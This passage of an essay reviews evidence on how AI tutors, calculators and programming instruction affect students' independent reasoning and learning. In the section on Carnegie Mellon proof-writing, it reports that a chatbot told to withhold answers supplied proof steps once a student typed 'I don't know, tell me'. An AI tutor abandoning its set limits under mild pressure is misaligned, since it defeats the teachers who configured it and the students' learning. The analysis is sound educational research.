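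Students sent an average of 0.9 messages per exercise session. If 14.5% of those contained a question or some reasoning, students sent about one such message every eight sessions. Students who rarely put their reasoning into words are unlikely to get much better at it.

However, the logs probably understate how much students were thinking. An answer like "48" may be a guess or the result of careful work, and a tutor that asks question after question invites short replies. A student who corrects a mistake without messaging anyone has reasoned independently, which is what schools want. The logs show that few students thought aloud with Khanmigo, but not how many were avoiding thought.

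### Students who hardly log on

Younger children used an AI reading tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised trials with 355 elementary students in two districts. Some students were assigned to use the tutor alone. Others had a human helper who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. The helpers were after-school staff in one district and middle school students in the other. The schedule allowed for at least two half-hour sessions a week.

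Among the students working alone, 39% in one district and 47% in the other never used the tutor. The whole group averaged 2.2 and 5.2 minutes a week, far below the 30 minutes the provider recommends. With a human helper, students used the tutor about 1 minute more a week in the first district and 4 minutes more in the second, and they read 71% and 80% more stories. Their reading scores didn't improve, which is unsurprising because even the larger increase totaled less than two hours over the trial.

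Carly Robinson, who led the research, told Chalkbeat (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026) that this doesn't necessarily mean AI tutoring doesn't work. She is right, because hardly anyone used the tutor enough to test it. The trials are also weak evidence about children's choices. Students used the tutor in only four or five weeks, on average, of programs that lasted 14 to 31 weeks, but first-graders don't set their own schedules, and much of the shortfall may reflect sessions that never took place. The students who used the tutor tended to be stronger readers already, which fits Reich's pattern of technology mostly helping the students who need it least.

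The Tennessee trial ended before schools received Khan Academy's redesign, in which Khanmigo prompts students to explain their answers. During the trial, in January 2026, Khan Academy made a smaller change so that the chat window opened automatically rather than after a click. *One Click Away* reports no detectable change in how often students sent messages, so the extra click was evidently not the main obstacle.

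The redesign could still do better, because it asks for something specific while the student is already working. The geometry experiment suggests that explaining steps can help, provided students do it and get useful feedback. Much will depend on whether they can skip the question or get past it by typing "idk". If Khanmigo requires a real explanation, some students will give one, and others will look for a tool that doesn't require one.

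### Whether low use means low harm

A tutor that students rarely use seems unlikely to do them much harm, and Khanmigo probably didn't. It withheld answers, and maths scores rose slightly in the grades that used it. An average can hide harm to a few students, as it did with the eight who frequently gamed the system in 2004, but a student who tried to extract answers from Khanmigo would usually have got another question.

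The same reasoning doesn't work for AI as a whole, because a student who ignores the school's tutor can still give her homework to ChatGPT. *More Students Use AI for Homework* (Schwartz and Diliberti, 2026) reports on a survey of students for RAND. According to K-12 Dive, the share of middle schoolers using AI for homework rose from 30% in May 2025 to 46% in December, and the share of high schoolers rose from 49% to 63%. The middle schoolers were about the same age as the students in Tennessee. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* adds that 53% of the students surveyed used ChatGPT for school, more than used any other chatbot.

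Other surveys also find widespread use. In the autumn of 2025, 54% of American teenagers told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. Small (2026) notes in *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* that only 10% relied on them for most or all of it. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) reports that 70% of teenagers use AI for schoolwork and that nearly two-thirds of those users offload critical thinking to it, which would be a little under half of all teenagers. The surveys used different questions, and Common Sense Media (2026) included AI use during lessons, so the difference between 54% and 70% doesn't show that use rose.

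These figures also don't measure how much reasoning students gave up. "Help with schoolwork" could mean asking why a step works or pasting in the whole worksheet. Even students who sometimes let AI think for them may do so on tasks that teach them little. The surveys do rule out indifference to AI in general as the reason students are indifferent to AI tutors.

The Tennessee trial can't fill this gap because students in both groups of grades could use chatbots at home. If chatbots harmed both groups equally, the difference between their scores would stay the same. A trial of a guarded tutor can therefore show a small benefit while students' independent reasoning gets worse overall. It would detect the effect of home chatbots only if the tutor changed how much students used them, for example by teaching better habits or by frustrating students so that they turned to chatbots instead.

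The share of middle schoolers worried that using AI for schoolwork harms their critical thinking rose from 48% in February 2025 to 68% in December, according to Education Week (2026). Heather Schwartz of RAND pointed out that students' belief in the harm doesn't prove it. Students' use of AI for homework still rose over much of the same period. Similarly, students who used the Help Tutor could describe good use of help but didn't practise it, so lessons about the risks of AI may change what students say more than what they do.

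To find out whether students who ignore a guarded tutor go to an open chatbot instead, researchers would need records of each student's use of both. A trial could randomly assign classes to practise without AI, with an AI tutor that waits for questions, or with one that requires an explanation after each mistake. Volunteers in every group could share their chatbot histories, and all students would take tests without AI. If requiring explanations led to more reasoning and better unassisted work, and students didn't take more of their homework to chatbots, the tutoring view would gain a good deal of support. If students typed "idk" in class and pasted their homework into ChatGPT at night, the substitution view would be right about those students, even though the tutor's logs would look harmless.

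## What students can do alone after a tool has helped

People on both sides of the argument about AI tutors cite the calculator. One side points out that children still learned arithmetic after calculators arrived, and the other replies that a calculator never did the reasoning. In studies of calculators going back decades, some students learned with the tool and then took a test without it. Researchers have begun running similar experiments with AI, though many of these test students within the hour.

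### Arithmetic after calculators

Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, combined 79 reports on calculators in school maths. He concluded that using calculators alongside traditional teaching improved the average student's pencil-and-paper skills in every grade except the fourth, where sustained use appeared to harm those skills. He and his adviser, Donald Dessart, published the results as an article in 1986. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, applied Hembree's method to 53 studies, and her 2003 article covered 54.

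Hodgen, Foster and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three*, a review for England's Education Endowment Foundation, give the average effects from both articles:

| Test | Hembree and Dessart (1986) | Ellington (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, no calculators allowed | +0.14 SD (57 studies) | −0.02 SD (14 studies) |
| Calculation, calculators allowed | +0.64 SD (29 studies) | +0.32 SD (19 studies) |
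| Problem solving | +0.20 SD (33 studies) | +0.22 SD (12 studies) |

Students who had learned with calculators did about as well as other students on tests without calculators. They did much better on tests that allowed calculators, but that advantage mostly reflects what they could do with the tool.

Hodgen and colleagues rate this evidence as strong, and it probably is for the claim that calculators don't generally damage arithmetic. But most of the studies in Ellington's article tested students as soon as the teaching ended. She could not draw conclusions about whether skills lasted, or whether students could use a calculator well in other subjects, because too few studies checked. Hembree's conclusion is about calculators used alongside ordinary lessons, so it does not show what happens to children who never practise by hand.

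The fourth-grade result comes from seven studies, in which children who had used calculators scored 0.15 SD lower on tests without them than children who had not. Fourth graders are nine or ten, and many are still learning to multiply and divide larger numbers on paper, so the calculator may have replaced practice they needed. The result could also be due to luck, since a researcher who tests a dozen grades separately has roughly a one-in-four chance of finding at least one apparent harm where none exists. If calculators harm children who are still learning arithmetic, similar harm would probably have appeared in the first three grades, but it did not.

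International test scores from 2007 are consistent with the idea that the effect of calculators depends on age. Jeremy Hodgen found that pupils aged nine or ten did worse in countries that let them use calculators freely than in countries that restricted or banned them. At 13 or 14, pupils with free use did better than those in countries with a ban. This is weak evidence about the effect of calculators because the countries differ in many other ways.

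The Calculator-Aware Number project in England suggests that even young children can have access to calculators for years without losing arithmetic skills. Pupils could use them throughout primary school, but teachers also taught mental methods, such as breaking numbers into parts, and expected pupils to judge when a calculator was worth using. In a 1998 follow-up, Kenneth Ruthven found that these pupils understood arithmetic better, did it more fluently and used calculators less than a comparison group. The project changed the entire number curriculum, so the gains may have had little to do with the calculators.

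### When the calculator is a fair precedent

These results suggest that a tool is likely to hurt students' unassisted performance when it does a step that the lesson is meant to teach and that they can't yet do alone. If the lesson is about something else, or the students mastered the step long ago, the tool should do little harm.

In the ticket problem, a thirteen-year-old can use a calculator to divide 240 by 4 without losing anything important. She has known how to divide for years, and her lesson is about algebra. A nine-year-old who uses the same calculator for division exercises loses the practice they are meant to provide. An open chatbot deprives the thirteen-year-old of practice in the same way, because it writes 9*a* + 5(120 − *a*) = 840, the equation she is supposed to be learning to write. The fourth-grade result is therefore a closer precedent for a chatbot than the reassuring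 average.

The rule fits the calculator studies partly because it came from them, and it does not explain why younger children were not harmed. Experiments that give students AI and then take it away are a more independent test of the rule.

### GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

The Turkish experiment by Bastani and colleagues involved nearly a thousand students in four 90-minute maths sessions. According to an earlier draft of their paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a teacher reviewed a topic in each session, students practised it, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. The classes differed only in the practice stage, when some used their notes and textbook and others had either GPT Base, a plain chat interface, or GPT Tutor, which gave hints. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

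Students with only books averaged 28 out of 100 on the practice problems. GPT Base raised that by 14 points (48%) and GPT Tutor by 36 points (127%). On the exam, students who had practised with only books averaged 32. Those who had practised with GPT Base scored 5.4 points (17%) lower, and those who had practised with GPT Tutor scored 0.4 points lower, effectively no difference.

The 17% is relative to a low average score, so the loss is smaller than it sounds. It is about 0.2 SD in the units of the other studies, enough to move an average student to the 42nd percentile. The loss is measured against classmates who practised with a textbook. The students with GPT Base learned less than they could have in those 90 minutes, but they probably didn't forget any maths.

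The rule predicts this result. The practice was meant to teach students to solve that kind of problem, they were far from mastering it, and they most often asked GPT Base for the answer. GPT Tutor left more of the solving to them, and the loss almost disappeared.

The guardrails prevented harm but produced no benefit. Based on the draft's figures, the 95% interval for GPT Tutor's effect on the exam runs from a loss of about 0.11 SD to a gain of about 0.08 SD. Students who used GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice marks, then did no better alone than students who had practised with a textbook, although they believed they had. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less. Teachers relying on practice marks or students' impressions would have missed the problem.

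GPT Tutor may have done less harm than GPT Base not only because it withheld answers, but also because its instructions included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base got the answer right only 51% of the time. Bastani and colleagues checked whether its mistakes had misled students, in which case students should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems it tended to get wrong. They found no clear sign of this for errors of logic, which were by far the most common, and only a faint sign for arithmetic errors. Copying is therefore the more likely cause of the harm. If so, a current model that gets every practice problem right would raise practice marks further but would not improve exam results.

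### Giving up sooner

Students can also do worse alone because they stop trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured this in three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. (Grace Liu, the lead author, is not the Liu who ran the Maryland trial.) Two experiments used fraction problems, such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10), and one used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

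Participants in one randomly assigned group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for most of the session. The researchers had already given the model each fraction problem and its solution, so participants could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the sidebar without warning and gave everyone three more problems to do alone. Participants could answer each problem or click a button to skip it.

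| Last three problems | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. Exclusions removed 26% of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left fewer weak participants in the group without AI. The second experiment screened everyone with a short test before the AI was available, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 0.45 SD to 0.20 SD. It is the most trustworthy of the three experiments because of this screening and because it was the largest. In that experiment, the difference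 in how often people skipped problems was too small to rule out chance, although it was statistically significant in the other two.

In all three experiments, about half of the gap in problems solved comes from extra skipping and the rest from extra wrong answers. Skipping didn't reduce the participants' pay, which was fixed, and they had no further use for fractions. A student in an exam has more reason to keep going, so the effect on persistence may be smaller in school. But it could be larger for homework, where a student who gives up on a problem can go straight back to the AI.

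The rule predicted little loss here. Everyone in the second experiment had solved at least one simple fraction problem unaided, and the comparison group got 77% of the final problems right, so most people already knew the method. A lack of warm-up could explain the gap. The comparison group had just worked through 11 problems and seen the right answer after each mistake, while many of the others had been typing requests. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that people get used to finishing a task in seconds, so ordinary effort starts to feel excessive, or that they get fewer chances to find out what they can do. They tested neither idea. If either is right, students who had mastered a skill would keep it but could still become less willing to use it. The calculator studies would be a poor guide to that willingness because they concentrated on test scores and attitudes to maths.

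How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had it said they used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% in the comparison group, which never had AI. These results don't establish that guardrails would help, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who had it but said they ignored it solved 89%, well above the comparison group, although neither group had used AI. They were evidently better at fractions or more determined, even though the screening test had found no significant difference. The people who asked for hints may have been different too.

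### When AI explains a text

Unlike the Turkish trial, which found a loss, a German trial found a gain among students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* reports that university students spent 25 minutes with seven pages of an economics textbook, then took a multiple-choice test without the book or the AI. A random third had only the text, another third could question the tutor throughout the reading, and the rest had to read for 10 minutes before they could use it.

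Students who had the tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those who had only the text. Students who had to read before using the tutor scored 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had predicted, before collecting any data, that reading first would work best. The difference between the two AI groups narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance, so the trial is weak evidence that making students wait does harm, and it doesn't support the idea that waiting helps.

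Students who had immediate access to the tutor read for nearly six minutes, on average, before asking it anything, and they asked more questions as they went on. Those who had to wait sent a burst of questions as soon as they could. It may be better to clear up confusion when it arises than to read on without understanding. The comparison group was also at a disadvantage. Nobody could take notes or highlight the text, so students without AI could do nothing but read for 25 minutes.

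The rule explains the difference from Turkey fairly well. The German students had no exercises to hand over to the AI. They had to understand and remember a text, and the AI could explain it, but they had to do the remembering themselves. They also earned money only from the tests, whereas in Turkey the practice problems counted towards students' grades, so copying an answer could improve a grade immediately. Schools that grade homework give students the same incentive to copy.

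Essay writing should be more like the Turkish case, since the purpose of an essay assignment is usually to have students compose an argument, and a chatbot can do all of that for them. The best-known study is Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues' *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), from MIT, whose subtitle refers to an "accumulation of cognitive debt" among people who write essays with AI. Liu and colleagues count it among the studies with small samples. Reliably detecting a loss the size of the Turkish one, 0.2 SD, takes about 390 people in each group, so a small study can at best suggest that a large effect exists, and can't show how much a term of AI-written essays would set a student back.

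### Weeks of proofs

University students who had AI help for several weeks also did better work while using it but no better without it. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026) studied 153 students at Carnegie Mellon who were learning to write mathematical proofs. A randomly chosen half got two AI tools after the first midterm, and the rest got them after the second. One tool was a chatbot instructed not to give final answers or complete proof steps. The other commented on proofs only after a student submitted an attempt.

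During the period when only one group had the tools, its homework scores were 2.6 points higher, after adjusting for earlier homework. On the second midterm, which students took without AI, that group scored 2.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 5.6 points to a gain of 0.7. Scores on the first midterm had a standard deviation of about 12 points, so a worthwhile gain looks unlikely, but a loss of nearly half a standard deviation remains possible.

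The trial is not a clean test of the rule because students got both proof steps and criticism of their own attempts. The course taught students to construct proofs, so under the rule, the first kind of help should have lowered exam scores and the second should not have. The course also let everyone use outside AI for homework. If the comparison group was asking ChatGPT for proofs, the trial would understate any harm from AI.

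The chatbot's guardrails failed when students pressed it mildly for answers. In one exchange, a student replied to its guiding question with "I don't know, tell me", and it supplied the step. The student then asked for the answer, and the chatbot gave the next step. By an automated count, about half of the students who used the chatbot began at least one session by asking for a complete solution. These were 2024 models, and newer ones may be harder to talk into giving answers.

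Even when the chatbot gave a hint rather than the answer, it could mislead a student. One student, counting the five-card hands that contain exactly two jacks, chose the jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards, then a suit for each. That method misses every hand in which two of the other cards share a rank, such as two jacks, two kings and a five. The chatbot instead hinted that the method counted some hands more than once, so a student who followed the hint would have looked for the wrong error.

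Once everyone had access, students who sent more messages to the chatbot did worse on the third midterm, by about 3 points for every 100 messages. Chen and colleagues think students were getting proof steps from the chatbot without practising them, and they recommend against using open-ended chatbots as tutors. Their evidence doesn't support such a firm recommendation. Less confident students used the chatbot more. The analysis adjusts for confidence and the previous exam score, but a student who had just started to struggle would still both send more messages and do worse.

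Use of the feedback tool showed no such link with lower scores. That makes its design promising, since students have to try a step before getting AI feedback on it. But students chose how much to use each tool, so only a trial that assigned the tools separately could show that one is better.

Unrestricted AI does not always produce a measurable loss. Chen and colleagues describe a randomised experiment by Bassner and colleagues in which students spent 90 minutes on a programming exercise with a tutor that gave hints, with unrestricted ChatGPT or with no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither gained significantly more knowledge than the group without AI. As in Turkey, the tutor that gave hints brought no clear benefit once students no longer had it.

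### A decade of word problems

Experiments show what AI can do to students who receive it in a particular setting. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for a change in how students study outside experiments, using ten years of records from the maths learning platform ALEKS. Four of the paper's five authors work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS.

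They compared two kinds of exercise. Word problems like the one about the theatre tickets are plain text, so a student can paste them into a chatbot and copy the answer back. In graph problems, the student has to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen, which is much harder to hand over to a chatbot. If students are using chatbots, time spent should fall mainly on the word problems, whereas it should fall on both kinds if students just became faster or lazier.

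In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time students spent on word problems fell relative to graph problems by 27% in college courses, 31% in high school courses and 9% in middle school courses. There was no detectable change in fifth grade. College placement tests showed a similar but smaller pattern when students took them unsupervised, but not when they were supervised. Nobody recorded whether any student used AI, but it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all these results.

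The evidence that students also learned less is weaker. On supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. For a question that 70% of students used to answer correctly, this is a drop to about 64%. The estimate comes from about 6,700 answers, and its 95% interval runs from a drop to 57% to almost no drop. The records for this comparison begin in mid-2020, so the period before ChatGPT overlaps with the pandemic, when schooling was far from normal.

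The odds of a correct answer rose by 85% on unsupervised tests while supervised scores fell, and Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could push the two results in opposite directions. The rise is good evidence that students use AI on unsupervised tests. But they would do that whether or not they had learned less beforehand, so the rise doesn't show why supervised scores fell. The data also don't show that the students who hurried through their exercises were the ones who later got the questions wrong.

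Even so, the result fits the rule. Word problems are meant to teach students to turn a story into an equation. Most students doing them haven't mastered that step, and a chatbot can do it in seconds. Unlike with calculators, older students changed their habits most and the youngest didn't change theirs at all. Fifth graders probably have less chance than older students to use a chatbot unsupervised, whereas schools provided the calculators to the fourth graders in the calculator studies.

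### What a longer trial would need

Most of these tests took place within minutes of the AI help, and the Carnegie Mellon exam within weeks. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by André Barcaui that found lasting losses among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework, but one trial is limited evidence. A loss could fade when students revise for exams, or grow when a new topic depends on one they never properly learned.

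The four sessions in the Turkish trial covered about 15% of the semester's maths. If students lost 5.4 points on those topics and nothing on the others, they would lose 0.15 × 5.4, or 0.8 points out of 100, on an exam covering the whole semester, which hardly anyone would notice. If they practised every topic with GPT Base, they would lose 5.4 points, and more only if weakness in one topic spread to the next, as it might from equations to functions. A trial therefore has to last at least a school year to test whether losses spread, and it should test students again after the summer.

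A new trial should also separate factors that earlier trials changed together. An open chatbot and a guarded tutor should both have the correct solutions, so that they differ only in whether they give those solutions to students. To test whether mastering a skill first matters, another group could start with the guarded tutor and get the open chatbot for each skill once they have shown they can do it without help. If the calculator is a good precedent, that group should do about as well alone as students who never had AI, and have more time for harder problems.

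The final tests should include problems unlike those students practised, and some hard enough to tempt students to give up, with marks at stake. Such a trial would be large. The estimate of 390 students per group to detect a loss of 0.2 SD assumes that students are randomised individually, but schools would more likely assign whole classes. With classes of 25 and 15% of the variation in scores between classes, each group would need 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6 times as many students, or about 1,800 in 72 classes. Adjusting for earlier marks, as Bastani and colleagues did, would reduce that number considerably.

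Finding a comparison group without AI would be harder than finding enough students, because most teenagers already use chatbots for schoolwork. Few schools would agree to give students an open chatbot for a year to test whether it does harm. They might instead agree to have a random half of classes practice at school, on paper and under supervision, while the other half keep practicing at home with any tools they like.

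## Whether classroom technology taught thinking that carried over

Schools bought calculators and tutoring software to help with particular subjects. In the 1980s, many also bought computers to teach children to program, hoping this would improve their thinking in general. If that had worked, it would be the best precedent for hoping that students who explain their algebra to an AI tutor will reason better about other things too.

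### Logo and the classroom chores

Logo is a programming language for children that the MIT mathematician Seymour Papert helped create in the late 1960s. A child types commands that steer a "turtle", which draws a line as it moves. Suppose she wants to draw a triangle with equal sides. She knows that each corner measures 60 degrees, so she tells the turtle to go forward 50 steps and turn right 60 degrees, and to do this three times. The turtle draws half a hexagon instead. To fix the program, she has to notice that the turtle turns through the outside angle, which is 120 degrees.

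Papert thought that programming computers would change how children approached problems of every kind. In 1980 he wrote that children who teach a computer how to think "embark on an exploration about how they themselves think". He expected much of this to happen without organised teaching.

Pea and Kurland (1984), in *Logo Programming and the Development of Planning Skills*, tested the claim that programming will discipline children's thinking through their own explorations. They distinguished this from a weaker claim, that programming can discipline thinking if a teacher uses it to teach thinking skills. They found the weaker claim plausible but said nobody had tested it.

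To test whether programming improved planning, researchers gave children a map of a classroom and six chores, such as watering the plants and pushing in 17 chairs, and asked for the shortest route on which one person could do everything. A good plan breaks up the chores and regroups the pieces by place, so that the person wipes a table and pushes in its chairs on the same visit. Programmers do something similar when they break a large task into procedures. In the first study, 32 children at a private school in Manhattan did the task twice, four months apart. Half of them were in classes that spent about 30 hours programming in Logo over the year. The Logo children's plans were no more efficient than the other children's, and the Logo children were no better at revising their plans. A second study the following year, with a computer version of the task, also found no difference.

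With 16 children in each group, the first study could reliably detect only a very large effect, of about one standard deviation. The Logo children's average scores were higher. Among the younger children, final plans in the second session averaged 86 for the Logo group and 67 for the comparison group, where 100 means a route as short as the researchers' best. But the Logo group had already been 23 points ahead at the end of the first session, so four more months of Logo did not widen the gap. Pea and Kurland had also chosen Logo children who had already spent a lot of time programming, and these children may have been better planners to begin with. The study counts against the large, spontaneous improvement that Papert had led schools to expect, though it can't rule out a modest benefit.

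Douglas Clements and Dominic Gullo got a more positive result in *Effects of computer programming on young children's cognition* (1984). They randomly assigned 18 first graders to 12 weeks of programming or computer-assisted instruction. The children who programmed then did better on tests of reflectiveness and divergent thinking (coming up with many different ideas), and were better at noticing when they hadn't understood something and at describing directions. They did no better on measures of general cognitive development.

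Random assignment makes this study's design better than Pea and Kurland's, but with only 18 children, chance may have exaggerated the gains. Describing directions is also close to steering the turtle, so that gain may not have carried over very far.

### Near transfer, far transfer and the comparison group

Researchers distinguish between near and far transfer. A child might learn to draw a house in Logo by writing one procedure for the square and another for the triangle. Breaking a more complicated drawing into parts the same way would be near transfer, while doing so with a history essay or a morning's chores would be far transfer. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on how much two tasks have in common, which would make far transfer rare. Thorndike later tested the old belief that Latin trains the mind, and thought he had disproved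 it.

Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2018), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, combined 105 studies with about 9,000 participants. Learning to program raised scores on programming tests, which they count as near transfer, by 0.75 SD, and scores on tests of other skills by 0.47 SD. Among those other skills, the gains were largest for creative thinking (0.73 SD) and maths (0.57 SD). Reasoning, which included logical puzzles and critical thinking, improved by 0.37 SD, and literacy did not improve.

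The size of the far-transfer effect depended heavily on what the comparison group was doing, so the result supports Papert less than it first appears to. Students who learned programming scored 0.64 SD higher than students who had their usual lessons, but 0.15 SD higher than students who had other training aimed at the same skill. The smaller difference would move an average student only from the 50th percentile to the 56th. About 70% of all the results came from comparisons with usual lessons.

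An easy comparison can make a program look better than it is. Children who get robots, a new activity and an enthusiastic visitor from a university may try harder on the test afterwards, whatever the activity was. They also get extra practice solving problems, which a board game might have provided just as well. The 0.15 SD figure excludes most of that advantage, but it could understate what programming teaches. In one study the comparison children were trained in reasoning, so a tie would have meant that programming taught reasoning as well as lessons designed to do it.

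Published studies also reported larger far-transfer effects than unpublished reports and theses, which suggests that some weaker results were never published. Scherer and colleagues are probably right to conclude that far transfer from programming exists, but a school with 25 hours to teach reasoning shouldn't expect programming to do much better than the alternatives.

A trial of whether AI tutors improve general reasoning would also need a comparison group given something equally new and meant to improve reasoning.

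### Teaching critical thinking on purpose

Pea and Kurland's weaker claim was that thinking improves when somebody teaches it. The largest body of evidence on this is a 2015 meta-analysis by Philip Abrami and colleagues, which a research group at the Technical University of Munich summarises in Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical thinking as an instructional goal* (2023). They collected 867 studies from 1930 to 2009 and based their main estimates on the better ones. Across 341 results, teaching critical thinking raised scores on general tests of it by 0.30 SD, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. Students' willingness to think critically, as distinct from their skill, rose by 0.23 SD, though that estimate is based on only 25 results.

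Critical thinking about the subject of the lessons improved more, by 0.57 SD. A student taught to question claims in chemistry gets better at it there, and somewhat better at it in other subjects. The cognitive scientist Daniel Willingham offers a reason in *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?*, a column for the American Federation of Teachers. He thinks some conventions, such as offering evidence for a claim, are useful in every field, but what counts as effective thinking differs from one field to another.

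In Clearing House Unterricht's table of results, class discussion alone raised critical thinking by 0.23 SD. Discussion combined with realistic problems raised it by 0.32 SD, and the two combined with mentoring raised it by 0.57 SD. This is somewhat encouraging for AI tutors, which are supposed to provide discussion and individual attention. But only 19 results involved discussion, realistic problems and mentoring together, every study predates language models, and a mentor can do things that a chat window can't, such as notice that a student has gone quiet.

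The table also shows that courses lasting two days or less produced gains of 0.66 SD, while those lasting more than a semester produced 0.23 SD. The difference is not statistically significant, and there were only 13 results for the shortest courses. Still, if critical thinking builds up with practice, the longer courses should have done better. Perhaps students in short courses took the test while the lesson was fresh.

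One study separates the effect of teaching from the effect of technology. Kaberman and Dori (2009) worked with more than 900 twelfth-grade chemistry students, who all used the same elaborate computer-based learning environment. Some of them first had a short training session in how to ask complex questions and sort them by type. Later, all the students had to examine claims such as those for a chocolate diet. The trained students did far better, and the computers can't explain the difference because both groups used them. But the test rewarded the same kind of question that the training had taught, so the very large effect is weaker evidence of far transfer.

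Argument-mapping software targets reasoning more directly than any other classroom technology. Students draw an argument as a diagram, with the conclusion at the top and the reasons and objections below it. Someone who maps "phones distract students, so schools should ban them" has to add the unstated step that a ban would reduce the distraction, and can then ask whether that is true. Simon Cullen and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, studied a 12-week university seminar in which students mapped passages of philosophy and got individual feedback every week. The seminar students' scores on logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance exam improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than comparison students' scores did.

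That is a large effect on a test that involves no maps. But the students were not randomly assigned to the seminar, and those who choose to spend a term analysing arguments may improve faster than others. The seminar students also got far more feedback than most courses provide. The result is a good reason to run a randomised trial in schools, with a comparison group that analyses the same passages and gets the same feedback without the software.

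### What technology trials left out

Unlike the programming studies, most trials of classroom technology weren't designed to test thinking. Ten of the better-known randomised trials covered One Laptop per Child in Peru (two trials), home internet in Lima, home computers in California, Cognitive Tutor in seven American states, AI-selected exercises in rural China, GPT-4 in Turkey, Gemini in Sierra Leone, and Khanmigo and NUMI in Tennessee. All ten mainly measured how students did in school subjects, usually maths. The three in Peru also included tests of general cognitive skill, such as Raven's matrices. None has a headline result on whether students could tell a trustworthy source from an untrustworthy one, or give good reasons for what they believed.

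Research on generative AI has had a similar gap. In *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*, a review for Microsoft, Kathleen Walker and Mihaela Vorvoreanu note that many early studies focused on motivation and engagement. They also point out that the meta-analysis of 69 ChatGPT studies, which Yan and colleagues criticised, relied on students' own reports for its evidence about higher-order thinking. Students can misjudge their own learning, as those who used GPT Tutor in Turkey did.

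Teaching that raises subject scores doesn't necessarily improve reasoning, even though students who do well in exams tend to reason well too. A tutor could raise algebra marks by drilling students in the six kinds of question that the exam always contains, without making them any better at a seventh kind. The reverse happened in Romania, where children with computers got lower grades but higher scores on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test.

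Subject scores are some evidence about thinking. In Abrami's meta-analysis, teaching critical thinking also raised subject knowledge by 0.33 SD, so the two can improve together when teachers aim at both. But past trials give no basis for predicting general judgement from a gain in maths.

### How to measure thinking for oneself

To test epistemic autonomy in the sense of self-reliance, students need problems that they must work out how to approach without being told. Ordinary word problems don't test this well because the class has usually just practised the method. A better item might be: "A school sells 120 tickets at 9 dollars for an adult and 5 for a child. How many adults came?" This can't be answered without the total ticket revenue. A student following a routine will probably produce a number anyway, while one who is thinking will say what else she needs to know. The test should also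 include unfamiliar problems that can be solved, let students give up, and record how long they keep trying.

Measuring well-governed trust requires a different test, in which the student gets advice and has to decide what to do with it. Her score could be the share of right answers she accepts minus the share of wrong ones she accepts. If an adviser gives her 10 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and she accepts eight of the right ones and three of the wrong ones, she scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Matheson's Codependent, who believes everything, would score 1 − 1 = 0, and his Maverick, who believes nothing, would also score 0, as both should.

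The test should include some answers the student can check herself and some she can't, with evidence of how often the adviser has been right on that topic. That would separate students who can only catch mistakes in familiar material from those who also know when to rely on someone else. She should also have to give her reasons, since she could guess correctly by luck.

Existing tests cover parts of this. In the Cornell Critical Thinking Test and the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, two of the most widely used, students assess short arguments without help. In one version of the Cornell test, they also decide which of two reports is more believable, which comes close to well-governed trust. But students know from the instructions that there is something to assess, so a student can do well on these tests and still accept whatever a chatbot writes when nobody has told her to be critical.

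Questionnaires such as the California Critical Thinking Disposition Inventory are meant to measure that everyday willingness by asking people to describe themselves. As with the self-reports in the ChatGPT studies, what people say they do can differ from what they do, as it did with the Help Tutor. Watching what students do when help is available and nobody has mentioned critical thinking would be slower and more expensive, but much more informative.

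### ChatGPT and causal reasoning at Bocconi

An experiment at Bocconi University in Milan measured students' reasoning and marks separately and found that they moved in different directions. In *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs?*, Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues (2026) studied 1,053 first-year students of economics, finance and management in the autumn of 2025. They randomly assigned 13 whole classes to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) access, short training in causal reasoning, both or neither.

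The training was a game with 12 questions about policies in an imaginary city. It taught students to set out a chain of cause and effect, explain why each link should hold, and say under what conditions a claim would be false. The other students got the same questions without lessons or feedback. Everyone then wrote up to 180 words of advice on how the university could get more alumni to notice and buy its branded merchandise.

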